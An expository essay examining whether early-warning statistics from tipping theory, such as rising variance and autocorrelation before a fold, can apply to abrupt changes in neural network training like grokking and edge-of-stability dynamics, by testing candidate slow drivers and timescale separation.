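# Do neural network training runs and model scaling series meet the slow-driver assumptions of tipping theory?

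## What early-warning statistics assume

Tipping theory is the study of systems that change abruptly although the conditions around them change slowly. It grew out of the mathematics of differential equations, and ecologists and climate scientists use it most, to study fisheries that collapse, lakes that turn murky and ocean currents that may shut down. Its best-known practical tool is a pair of early-warning statistics. Before some kinds of abrupt change, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, which physicists call critical slowing down. This raises the variance of the system's fluctuations and their autocorrelation, the correlation between measurements taken a fixed time apart. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces the idea from the physics of magnets to the theory of ecosystems and then to records of past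 climate, where rising autocorrelation preceded major transitions.

Artificial neural networks, the trained functions behind present AI systems, also sometimes change abruptly. A network's accuracy on a task can stay flat for most of a training run and then rise within a small part of it, and large models can sometimes do things that smaller models of the same design cannot. Whether early-warning statistics would work for these changes depends on whether training meets the assumptions used to derive them: an external condition that changes slowly, a state that settles, steady fast noise, and measurements spaced closely enough to capture the fluctuations. Even if these statistics fail, a method with other assumptions may be able to foresee abrupt changes in AI systems.

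### A lake with a slow driver

The standard example is a shallow lake that receives phosphorus from the farmland around it. The water stays clear and plants grow on the bottom when the phosphorus supply is low, but algae take over and turn the water cloudy when it is high. Either condition can persist over a range of intermediate supply, so the lake's present condition depends on its past. Once the lake has turned cloudy, the supply has to fall well below the level at which it turned before the water clears again.

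*Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012) simulates such a lake with a single equation. Its state variable, the quantity that settles towards an equilibrium and may jump to another one, is the phosphorus in the water. Its control parameter, or slow driver, is the stock of phosphorus in the watershed's soil, which rises linearly from 600 to 1,100 grams per square metre. Phosphorus washes in from the soil, leaves the lake at a rate proportional to the amount in the water, and returns from the sediment through recycling, which is almost absent at low phosphorus levels and increases steeply around a level of 2.4. This recycling is the feedback that gives the lake its second stable state. Random shocks to the recycling provide the noise.

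The statistics depend more on how fast the lake and soil change than on the chemistry. The model's loss coefficient is 0.85, so a small excess of phosphorus, far from the threshold, shrinks to about a third of its size in 1/0.85, or roughly 1.2, time units. This is the relaxation time, and its inverse is the recovery rate. The soil stock takes 1,000 time units to complete its rise. The lake therefore stays very close to the equilibrium for the current soil stock until it nears the threshold, which is to say it is quasi-stationary. *Early warning signals for critical transitions* (Lade and Gross, 2011) makes the same assumption explicit. It treats the system before the transition as being in equilibrium only on a fast timescale, while an outside parameter changes on a slow one.

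In Brock and Carpenter's simulations, the variance rose before the jump. In the run they show in detail, it rose at least five time steps before the steepest point, a short lead in a series of 10,000 steps. Detecting early warnings in data from real lakes has proved even harder (O’Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*).

### Fast and slow equations

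Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, wrote the arrangement as a fast-slow system, a pair of equations in which one variable moves much faster than the other:

x′ = f(x, y)

y′ = εg(x, y)

Here x is the state variable, y is the control parameter, a prime means the rate of change, and ε is a small positive number. Setting ε to zero holds y constant. The equilibria for that y are the values of x at which f is zero, and plotting them against y gives a curve. When ε is small but not zero, a trajectory that starts near a stable stretch of the curve quickly approaches it and then moves slowly along it, at a distance of order ε.

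Kuehn defines a critical transition as a point on this curve where stability is lost, which the system approaches slowly along a stable stretch and leaves quickly. The most common example is the fold bifurcation, a threshold at which a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and vanish, so the state must jump. Other thresholds, such as the supercritical Hopf bifurcation, do not meet this definition. In a Hopf bifurcation of this kind, a steady state gives way to an oscillation that starts at zero size and grows gradually, without a jump. Recovery slows down near this threshold too, so critical slowing down is a sign that an equilibrium is losing stability, but it does not show whether a jump will follow.

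In the general form, g may depend on x, so the slow variable can respond to the state. For most of the analysis, Kuehn sets g equal to 1, so the slow variable advances at a constant rate regardless of the state. Both versions need a small ε. If ε is not small, the system has no curve of equilibria to follow, and its fluctuations can't be used to infer the stability of one.

### From the noisy fold to the two statistics

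The simplest equation with a fold and some noise is

dX = −(X² + λ)dt + σdW

where λ is the control parameter, σ the strength of the noise, and dW a stream of independent random kicks. As long as λ is negative the deterministic part vanishes at two values of X, namely +√|λ| and −√|λ|. The upper one is stable and the lower one unstable. As λ rises to zero they approach each other, and at zero they merge. Beyond that X has nowhere to rest and runs off towards minus infinity.

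Suppose λ stands still for the moment, and let u be the distance of X from the stable equilibrium. Substituting X = √|λ| + u turns the deterministic part into −2√|λ|u − u². For small u the squared term is negligible, which leaves

du = −αu dt + σdW, with α = 2√|λ|

The coefficient α is the recovery rate. Without noise, a disturbance would shrink as exp(−αt). Noise adds variance at the rate σ² per unit of time, and the pull towards equilibrium removes it at the rate 2α times the current variance, so the two balance when the variance is σ²/(2α). After a lag Δ, a fraction exp(−αΔ) of the initial deviation remains on average and the rest is new noise, so the autocorrelation between measurements separated by Δ is exp(−αΔ). As λ approaches zero, α also approaches zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

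| Distance to the fold | Recovery rate α | Relaxation time | Variance (in units of σ²) | Autocorrelation at lag 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.90 |

From the top row to the bottom one, the recovery rate α falls from 2 to 0.2, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Much of this change happens near the fold, because α is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. Three quarters of the way to the fold, the variance has only doubled.

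The values in the autocorrelation column depend strongly on the lag. At a lag of 5, the same approach takes the autocorrelation from practically zero to 0.37. At a lag of 0.005, it goes from 0.990 to 0.999, a change that few data sets could resolve. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the speed of return to equilibrium as the more fundamental measure. This speed is α = −ln(ρ)/Δ, where ρ is the autocorrelation at lag Δ. It does not depend on how often one samples, provided the samples are close enough together to catch the decay.

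Variance has a different weakness because it depends on σ as well as α. If the noise grows by 41 per cent, the variance doubles even though the equilibrium is as stable as before. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes point out that one cannot distinguish this from genuine slowing down using the variance record alone. Steady noise is therefore one of the assumptions, and estimating the recovery rate directly gives some protection when that assumption fails.

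The fold also makes it possible to estimate when the jump will happen. Since α² = 4|λ|, α² falls in a straight line when the driver moves at constant speed, and extending that line to zero gives the estimated time. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues examined when such forecasts have skill. They argue that a forecaster needs a wide gap between the speeds of driver and system, noise that is small compared with the system's own dynamics, a reliable estimate of stability, and a trend that continues. The fluctuations carry no information about the last requirement, because it concerns the driver's future. In one of their simulated tests, the fold lies at a parameter value of 2 and the driver moves toward either 3 or 1. Stability falls at first in both sets of runs, but the driver reaches the fold only in the runs that head for 3.

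### Three timescales

The derivation held λ still and treated the noise as a series of unconnected kicks. In reality neither is exactly true, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, state how nearly true they have to be. The noise must be much faster than the relaxation of the state, and the relaxation must be much faster than the driver, whose timescale they take as the remaining distance to the threshold divided by the speed of approach. If the noise were as slow as the relaxation, its own persistence would appear in the autocorrelation and pass for slowing down. If the driver were as fast as the relaxation, the state would trail behind a moving equilibrium, and formulas that describe a frozen λ would not apply to it. (They also show that a measurement which mixes in stable directions of a large system can mask the rise until very late.)

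Thompson and Sieber had earlier proposed a similar inequality. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) reviewed it in *Tipping points in open systems* and noted that a driver's speed is hard to define without choosing particular coordinates, and that there is no general reason to expect the inequality to hold in a given system. It therefore has to be checked case by case.

The slow-driver assumption always fails close to a fold, however slow the driver. If λ drifts towards zero at a constant rate r, the driver's timescale is |λ|/r and the relaxation time is 1/(2√|λ|). As λ approaches the fold, the driver's timescale shrinks to zero while the relaxation time grows without limit, so the two must become equal, which happens at |λ| = (r/2)^(2/3). The early-warning statistics are valid only when |λ| is well above that value, which is about 0.006 for r = 0.001.

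Suppose "much faster" means ten times faster. Then with r = 0.001, the formulas hold until the distance falls to about 0.029, where the variance is 5.8 times its value at distance 1. They don't apply to the bottom row of the table, at distance 0.01, because the driver's timescale there is only twice the relaxation time. At r = 0.01, the usable rise in variance is 2.7-fold. At r = 0.1, it is about 26 per cent, which would be hard to tell from chance in most data.

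The same exponent describes how late the jump comes. Kuehn cites a theorem that a slowly driven system passes the fold by an amount of order ε^(2/3) before it jumps. In Lade and Gross's simulation of an animal population under slowly rising mortality, for example, the equilibrium vanished at time 12.5, but the population did not begin to crash until about 13.5.

The need for data limits the driver's speed further, because the driver keeps moving while the variance is being estimated. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) derives a formula for the length of record needed to distinguish a raised variance from its starting value. For the first two rows of the table, the formula gives about 56 time units to detect a doubling of the variance at 95 per cent confidence. With r = 0.001, the parameter moves by 0.056 in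 that time, which is tolerable when the remaining distance is 0.25. With r = 0.01, the distance shrinks from 0.81 to 0.25 in the same time, so λ is not nearly constant. The driver's timescale in that second case is still 25 times the relaxation time, so a factor of ten is too lenient for someone who has a single time series.

Noise also sets a limit, because random kicks can push the state over the unstable equilibrium before the system reaches the fold. The 2023 paper also gives the average wait for such a jump. With σ = 0.1, it is about 46,000 time units at a distance of 0.1 from the fold and about 130 at a distance of 0.04. A driver at r = 0.001 takes another 40 time units to get from 0.04 to the fold, so an early jump becomes a real possibility there. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated the two limits together for parameter values fitted to North Atlantic sea-surface temperatures. In a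 simulated approach lasting 110 years, with a 50-year window, variance was a usable warning only from about 47 to about 16 years before the threshold.

### What faster driving does to the warning

Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, tested how driving speed affects these statistics in simulations of a fold. They generated 5,000 series with a moving driver and measured how well trends in variance and autocorrelation distinguished them from series with a fixed driver. Skill depended on the ratio of the system's timescale to the driver's. With the best possible window length, the statistics had some skill below a ratio of about 0.1 and essentially none above it. With a poorly chosen window, that limit could drop below 0.01. This test is easier to pass than the single-series calculation above, because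 it requires only a result better than chance.

Clarke and colleagues then estimated the ratio for parts of the climate, taking 50 years as the timescale of warming. They got 20 to 300 for the Greenland ice sheet, 1 to 4 for the Amazon rainforest, and 0.3 to 6 for the Atlantic overturning circulation. Only convection in the southern polar gyre, at 0.1 to 1, reaches the range in which the statistics begin to work. The slow-driver assumption is therefore doubtful for several of the systems that made the method famous, and a training run that failed it would not be unusual. Clarke and colleagues suggest comparing many places at one moment instead of following one place over time. In their model, this approach kept some predictive skill at ratios near 1 as long as the places were only weakly linked.

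Laboratory experiments support this. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, used a Rijke tube, a metre-long duct with air flowing through it past an electrically heated wire mesh. When the heater power passes a threshold, the quiet air in the duct starts a loud, self-sustaining oscillation. The state variable is the sound pressure, which they recorded 10,000 times a second, and the control parameter is the heater power, which they raised by turning up the voltage. When they gave the tube time to settle at each setting, the oscillation started at about 600 watts. When they raised the voltage without pausing, it started at a higher power, about 470 watts higher at a rate of 120 millivolts a second.

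The alarm sounded when the autocorrelation crossed 0.4, and the warning time ran from then until the oscillation was growing fastest. Warning time scaled as the ramp rate to the power −0.76 ± 0.10, so doubling the rate cut the warning time by about 40 per cent, and a tenfold increase left about a sixth of it. If the alarm had always sounded at the same voltage gap before the jump, the exponent would have been −1. Warning time fell less steeply than that, probably because faster ramps also delayed the jump.

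A second indicator, the Hurst exponent, measures how persistent a signal is over a range of timescales. It lost warning time at a similar rate, with an exponent of −0.84. It is a precursor in the broad sense of a measurable change that comes before an abrupt one, whether or not it reflects critical slowing down. Variance was a poor indicator in this apparatus because it rose only when the oscillation itself did.

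The tube undergoes a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, an abrupt jump into oscillation, rather than a fold. Pavithran and Sujith's computer model of the tube also produced a power law, but with different exponents. Other systems will therefore probably show an effect in the same direction but with different exponents.

Researchers can also measure recovery directly, by perturbing a system and timing its return. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, did this with a laser while they ramped its pump power through the threshold at which it starts to emit light. With the power held fixed, recovery was slowest at the threshold, as theory predicts. With the power rising, the slowest recovery came after the threshold, and further after it on faster ramps. Their formula gives shifts of 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4 per cent of the threshold power for three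 ramps, each twice as fast as the one before, and the measurements partly agreed. They saw no such delay when they ramped the power down. This threshold is again of another type (two equilibria exchange stability, and neither vanishes), but the experiment illustrates how critical slowing down can be clear and still peak too late to be useful as a warning.

### Tipping without a fold

A system can also change abruptly in two ways that involve no loss of stability. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations push the system out of the neighbourhood of an equilibrium that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change so fast that the system cannot keep up with an equilibrium that moves but never disappears. Either can happen without a prior rise in variance or autocorrelation.

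The evidence is firmer for noise-induced tipping. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) gives the abrupt warmings of the last ice age as a real example, and reports that transitions of this kind show none of the early-warning signals. There is some dispute about rate-induced tipping. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) cites the argument that there is no reason to expect the signals without a loss of stability, but counters it with a model in which they do appear. Ritchie and Sieber (2015) worked out that model in detail in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*. Variance and autocorrelation both rise in the model, but only some time after the equilibrium moves fastest.

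Variance and autocorrelation can also fall as a system approaches a threshold. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe this in ecological models where a slow change in conditions narrows the range of states from which the system can recover, while recovery within that range gets faster. Anyone who looks only for a rise would conclude that the system was getting safer, so using the test requires some prior idea of the mechanism.

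### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. It proceeds in gradient steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. In a simple version one step reads

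new w = w − ηg − ηkw

where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient, η for the learning rate and k for the strength of the weight decay. Time in a training run is usually a count of such steps, though one can also count the examples processed.

Each training step computes the gradient on a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch, because using all the data would be slow. The gradient therefore differs a little from its value on the full data, which causes random variation in the weight updates called minibatch noise. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Runs that differ only in their seed are called replicates. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one training step. Researchers who study a run after it has finished often have only its checkpoints.

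A scaling series is a set of models of one design, ordered by their number of weights, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train them. Weights are also called parameters, a different use of the word from "control parameter". Each model is trained separately, so no single system moves along the series.

Two kinds of abrupt change within a training run are grokking and the formation of induction heads. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and does poorly on everything else. Long afterwards, its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training, rises steeply. Researchers usually see this in small networks that learn arithmetic with a limited set of numbers. An induction head is part of the attention mechanism in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Attention lets the processing of one word draw on earlier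 words, and an induction head uses it to continue repeated sequences. If the text has contained "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "Lovelace". Induction heads tend to form within a short stretch of training.

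## What could act as the slow control parameter in a training run

The lake's slow driver is easy to identify because the surrounding soil gains phosphorus regardless of the lake's condition. In a training run, many things change slowly, and most depend on one another. The weights drift, the learning rate usually follows a schedule, and the loss becomes steeper or flatter around the current weights.

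The fast-slow equations suggest a test for a real driver, because setting ε to zero holds the control parameter constant. If changes in that parameter were moving the system towards a threshold, the approach should then stop and the state should settle at the equilibrium for that value. For example, a lake whose soil stock stops rising below the threshold stays clear, apart from the effects of noise. We can test a candidate driver in training the same way, by holding it constant while everything else continues and checking whether the network stops approaching the transition and settles.

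| Candidate driver | How to freeze it | Does it change in an ordinary run? |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Impossible while training continues | Yes |
| Learning rate | Keep the schedule at its present value | Usually |
| Strength of weight decay | Keep the coefficient constant | Usually not |
| Data mixture or number of examples | Keep sampling from the same data | Sometimes |
| Weight norm (the overall size of the weights) | Rescale the weights after every step | Yes |
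| Curvature of the loss | Remove the part of each step that changes the curvature | Yes |
| Data that the model collects itself | Stop collecting | Yes, in reinforcement learning |
| A recurrent network's weights, as drivers of its activity | Stop updating the weights | Yes |

### Training time

When the learning rate η and the weight decay k are constant, the formula for a gradient step does not depend on the step number, which only marks how far the weights have moved along their path. A researcher could save a checkpoint at step 20,000, reset the counter to zero and continue, and the run would go on as before. Resetting the soil stock, by contrast, would change the lake's future.

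Adam, a widely used optimizer that gives every weight its own step size, is a small exception because it includes a correction that depends on the step number. With the usual settings, the correction is within about 1 per cent of its final value after 4,600 steps, so it can't explain a transition much later than that.

In grokking, a network memorises its training data before it learns to generalise. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97, with half of the 9,409 possible sums as training data. Each run had a learning rate of 0.001, minibatches of 512 examples and a constant weight decay. The networks took about 1,090 epochs (passes through the training data) to generalise at a weight decay of 0.1, and about 83 at 2.0. No outside setting changed during a run, so whatever moved the networks from memorising to generalising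 must have been in the weights or in the optimizer's running averages.

The passage of time is not enough either. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) changed only which sums were in the training set, keeping its size, the network and the optimizer settings the same. They put each sum and its mirror image, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, together in either the training or the validation data. Validation accuracy stayed low in ten repetitions with different seeds and splits, while a random split with the same settings produced grokking.

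There is still a reasonable case for calling training time a control parameter. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews theories of very large networks in which a few summary quantities obey closed equations. In these theories, training time, learning rate, batch size and width all control transitions between kinds of learning. For someone choosing how long to train, the outcome can change sharply with that choice. Time may also be a proxy for a slow quantity inside the network, if that quantity advances steadily and the faster parts of the network barely affect it. The early-warning formulas would then apply to that quantity, and it is the one to freeze.

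### Settings that change from outside

The learning rate is external in the strict sense, since a schedule usually fixes it before the run begins. Under plain gradient descent, however, it does not move the equilibria. The weights stop changing when

g + kw = 0

and η has dropped out of this condition. What the learning rate does control is the speed of travel and, at high values, whether an equilibrium is stable.

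*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) provides evidence that, when the learning rate is low, it mainly sets how fast a network moves along its path. Lee and Lee trained image classifiers from the same initial weights with ten optimizers, at learning rates from one ten-millionth to about one, for 200,000 steps each. At low learning rates, the curves for different runs almost coincided when plotted against the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (adjusted for each optimizer's overall gain). If the schedule were frozen in this range, the network would keep moving along the same path at a constant speed and would still approach any transition on it. The schedule therefore fails the test at low learning rates.

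Weight decay is a better candidate because its coefficient k appears in the equilibrium condition. Raising k moves the equilibria towards smaller weights and could in principle remove one of them. But most training recipes keep k constant, so a researcher would have to change it deliberately during the run for it to act as the control parameter.

The number of training examples has a similar standing. In Bayesian learning theory, the result of learning is a probability distribution over all possible weights. Apart from the prior, each setting of the weights counts in proportion to exp(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L the average loss. Suppose one region of weight space has volume V₁ and loss L₁, and a smaller region has volume V₂ and a lower loss L₂. The smaller region takes over when n exceeds

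ln(V₁/V₂) / (L₁ − L₂)

If the first region is 22,000 times larger and the second has a loss 0.01 lower, the change happens at about 1,000 examples. Lavie and colleagues describe solvable models with similar sharp transitions, in which a task becomes learnable as the ratio of examples to parameters grows.

This theory gives each number of training examples, n, its own distribution and assumes the learner has reached it, but a network in training may not have. In Verma's runs, n was fixed from the start, so it was not changing when the transition came much later. Language models often see each example only once, so the number seen so far rises during the run. To test whether this rise drives a transition, one could stop supplying new text before the transition and keep training on the old text. If the network then settled without reaching the transition, n would be a plausible driver, but if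 the transition still came, that would point to something in the weights.

A gradual change in the data mixture is the closest analogue to the lake's soil stock. If a training team raises the share of computer code from 10 to 30 per cent over a run, the average loss that training minimises changes, and the equilibria move with it. The team can also stop the change at any point. Whether the mixture counts as a slow driver depends on how quickly the network settles for each mixture.

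### Phase diagrams and driven runs

Much of the evidence for control parameters in deep learning comes from phase diagrams, which show how the outcome of training depends on one or two settings. In Verma's diagram, networks almost always memorise when weight decay is below about 0.016, roughly 90 to 100 per cent of them generalise when it is between 0.1 and 2.0, and the attention heads all collapse to one pattern when it is 10. Verma calls weight decay a control parameter only in the limited sense that varying it takes the system through these three regions.

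Every point on the map is a separate run that began from random weights and kept the same weight decay throughout. A lake researcher could make a similar map by filling a thousand lakes and giving each a different soil stock. The map would show where newly filled lakes end up, but not the stock at which an already clear lake turns cloudy, because a lake's condition also depends on its past.

The boundary on such a map can arise without an equilibrium disappearing. Verma explains the three regions by comparing the regularised loss of competing solutions, which is the training loss plus weight decay times a measure of complexity. If memorising has training loss 0 and complexity 2, and generalising has training loss 0.01 and complexity 1, generalising has the lower regularised loss once weight decay exceeds 0.01. The memorising solution may still be stable at that value, so the comparison gives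 no reason to expect critical slowing down there.

The boundary may also depend on how long the runs last. Verma estimates the smallest sufficient weight decay by requiring the weight norm to complete 99 per cent of its decline before training ends:

k_c = 4.6 / (ηκT)

Here T is the length of training in epochs and κ is a factor fitted to data. With κ = 18.6 and 20,000 epochs, the formula gives a threshold of 0.0124, close to the measured 0.0158. Doubling the length of training would halve the threshold, and with unlimited training it would fall to zero. If the threshold were the weight decay at which an equilibrium disappears, it would not depend on the length of training.

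But the formula is not accurate enough to settle the matter. For 10,000 epochs it predicts a threshold of 0.025, but the threshold for the smaller networks was 0.0077 in Verma's runs of that length, which pooled four arithmetic operations. Across both network sizes, seven of 40 networks generalised at a weight decay of only 0.003. Verma also found that κ varied more than twofold between seeds.

Tian and colleagues mapped the share of mirrored sums on the same side of the split in the same way. Grokking was absent when the share was 100 per cent and gradually returned as it fell towards 70 per cent. Lee and Lee also tested different learning rates in separate runs. Researchers can use such maps to find settings worth studying more closely, but early-warning statistics need a driven run, in which one network settles, the setting then changes slowly, and the researcher tracks that network's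 fluctuations.

### The weight norm

Grokking can occur with every training setting held constant, so the slow quantity could be inside the network, and the weight norm is an obvious candidate. With learning rate η and weight decay k, weight decay alone would multiply the weights by 1 − ηk at each step, giving a decay time of about 1/(ηk) steps. A disturbance along a direction in which the loss has curvature h decays in about 1/(ηh) steps. The norm therefore changes more slowly by a factor of h/k, whatever the learning rate. For a curvature of 1 and a weight decay of 0.01, this factor is 100, which is large enough for a fast-slow description of that direction.

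In five of Verma's runs at a weight decay of 1, the norm approached its final value with a fitted time constant of about 50 to 120 epochs. This overlaps with the period in which the networks generalised, which is consistent with the norm driving the transition, but equally consistent with the norm falling as a result of the changes that brought about generalisation.

An intervention could separate the two, and Verma came close to one. In 19 usable runs, Verma clipped the weights once to a typical norm, and all 19 networks generalised. But the norm could change again from the next step on. Verma also timed the clip by when the attention heads differed most, which in the standard runs comes after generalisation. A proper test would hold the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step, starting during memorisation. If the networks then kept memorising without generalising for many times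 the usual delay, there would be a strong case for the norm as the control parameter.

### Curvature and the 2/η limit

Curvature is the closest match to a slow driver that anyone has measured in training. It is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and it varies with the direction of movement. Researchers call its largest value the sharpness.

The sharpness has a definite threshold. Suppose the loss along one direction is a parabola with curvature h, and the weights are a distance x from its lowest point. The gradient is hx, so one step of gradient descent gives

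new x = (1 − ηh)x

The distance to the lowest point shrinks as long as 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. When h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the lowest point and lands farther away on the other side. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is a curvature of 200.

Networks move towards this limit without anyone changing a setting. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with gradients computed on all the training data and found that sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, then hovers there. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. In another experiment, after a network had reached its limit of 200, they cut the learning rate at step 6,000, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness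 immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit. This is one of the few experiments in which researchers changed a real parameter within a single run, and it shows that the limit had been holding the sharpness down.

The driver is also slow enough for most of its approach to the threshold. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a run in which the sharpness took about 2,900 steps to reach its limit of 200. Suppose it had risen at a constant rate from near zero. Until the sharpness reached about 192, the time left before the limit would have been at least ten times the relaxation time along the sharpest direction. The two times would have become equal at about 197. As with the fold, the separation of timescales fails close to the threshold, but here only over the last few per cent of the rise.

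What happens at the limit is unlike a fold. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived a model with two variables. One is x, the displacement along the sharpest direction, and the other is y, the sharpness minus 2/η:

new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(α − βx²/2)

The constant α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly oscillations reduce it. Freezing y at a negative value makes x shrink at every step (by a tenth when η = 0.01 and y = −10), so the model passes both parts of the freezing test. In principle, the same freeze is possible in a real network by removing from each update the component that changes the sharpness.

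When y is free to move, it rises until it becomes positive and x begins to grow. Once x exceeds √(2α/β), the right-hand side of the second equation becomes negative and the sharpness falls. This makes the first equation stable again, so x shrinks and the cycle repeats. The state never jumps to a distant equilibrium. In Cohen and colleagues' 2021 experiments, the training loss spiked about 215 steps after the sharpness first crossed the limit, then resumed its long-term decline.

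Kuehn's analysis of critical transitions allows the driver to depend on the state, but requires it to keep advancing at some minimum rate near the threshold. The model of Damian and colleagues breaks that condition because the growing oscillation reverses the driver. The model still shows critical slowing down and a loss of stability, but the outcome resembles a gradual, supercritical Hopf bifurcation more than the collapse of a fishery. Fluctuations near the threshold also alternate in sign from step to step, which changes how the usual statistics behave.

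This pattern is not fully general. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with a common type of loss the sharpness fell at the end of training. They also note that almost nobody trains with full-data gradients, and that with minibatches the sharpness does not level off at 2/η. In Lee and Lee's experiments, the curvature rose only if it started below the limit, so it did not rise in runs with a high learning rate. They attribute changes in the curvature to the network and the data, and the limit to the optimizer and the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody has fully explained why curvature rises. The rate of increase has to be measured in each case, so it is hard to predict when the curvature will reach the limit.

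### How Adam moves the limit

Adam divides the step for each weight by the square root of v, a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Stability then depends on the curvature after this rescaling. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that with the usual momentum setting the rescaled sharpness rises to 38/η and stays there. Momentum alone, which averages the gradient over recent steps, raises the limit by a factor of 19. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), this higher limit may be one reason Adam tolerates a wide range of settings.

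Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues also took the values of v from the middle of one run, froze them, and trained the same kind of network from scratch. The rescaled sharpness again rose to 38/η, and the unscaled sharpness then largely stopped rising. With ordinary Adam, the unscaled sharpness usually kept rising because v changed to compensate, which moved the threshold while the network was approaching it.

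In some cases the optimizer itself also drives training towards the stability limit. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) analyses Adam on a simple loss with constant curvature, where gradient descent with a small enough learning rate would settle. As Adam gets closer to the minimum, the gradients shrink, so v, its running average of squared gradients, falls and the effective steps grow until they reach the stability limit. Beyond that limit the gradients grow, v rises and the steps shrink again. The paper's experiments show the same regulation in several kinds of network, including a medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2, when curvature is measured along the direction the optimizer is moving. For such a network, keeping the learning rate and weight decay constant does not guarantee that the weights settle at a point. They may keep oscillating and settle only on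 average.

### Drivers that respond to the model

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions. The data from those actions can drive the weights towards a transition, but changes in the weights also change the data the model collects next. Freezing the data as a driver means continuing to train the model on the data it already has, without collecting more.

How slowly such a driver changes depends on the training method. Suppose a system stores its last million experiences, samples its training data from them, and adds 100 new ones at each step. Replacing the whole store then takes 10,000 steps, so the data mixture may change slowly compared with some directions in the weights. If a system instead discards its data after every update, the data change as quickly as its behaviour does, and ε is no longer small.

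Even a data store that changes slowly may not move the system steadily toward a threshold. If a robot begins to fall more often as it nears a change in gait, the new data contain more falls, and learning from them may move the robot away from the change or speed it up. Kuehn's minimum-rate condition therefore needs to be checked in reinforcement learning, and a smooth trend in data from early in the run is not enough to establish it.

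Recurrent networks present a different arrangement, in which the weights themselves are the slow parameters. These networks process a sequence by repeatedly updating an internal activity, and their weights stay constant while they do so. A single unit illustrates this:

new a = tanh(2a + b)

The activity a is the state variable, and b is a trainable weight. At b = 0 the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative. If training slowly lowers b, the positive state merges with an unstable one and vanishes in a true fold at b ≈ −0.53, and the activity jumps from about 0.71 to −0.99. If training stops before b reaches that value, the activity settles and stays positive, so b passes the freezing test.

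In this example, the activity is the state and the weights are the driver. Critical slowing down would appear as the activity taking longer to recover from a disturbance while the network reads a sequence. A fold in the activity does not imply that fluctuations of the weights between training steps would also show a warning. A large network also has many weights that change together, in directions that depend on its activity. Such folds can come with jumps in the loss, but standard transformers have no comparable internal activity that settles while the weights stay fixed.

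### Can the weights keep up?

For an external driver such as a data mixture, the remaining requirement is that the network settles much faster than the driver changes. Near a minimum, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a disturbance along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh at each step. After t steps, a fraction (1 − ηh)^t remains, which is close to exp(−ηht) when ηh is small, so the relaxation time is about 1/(ηh) steps.

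Take a learning rate of 0.0003 and a driver that needs the whole of a 100,000-step schedule to make its change.

| Curvature h | Relaxation time in steps | As a multiple of the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,300,000 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 330,000 | 3.3 |
| 0.033 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 330 | 0.003 |

Only directions with a curvature well above 1/30 can follow the driver. If "much faster" means ten times faster, the curvature must exceed about 1/3. The requirement becomes stricter as the remaining distance to a threshold shrinks. A learning rate that falls linearly to zero halves the total distance the weights can travel, which doubles the two figures to 1/15 and about 2/3.

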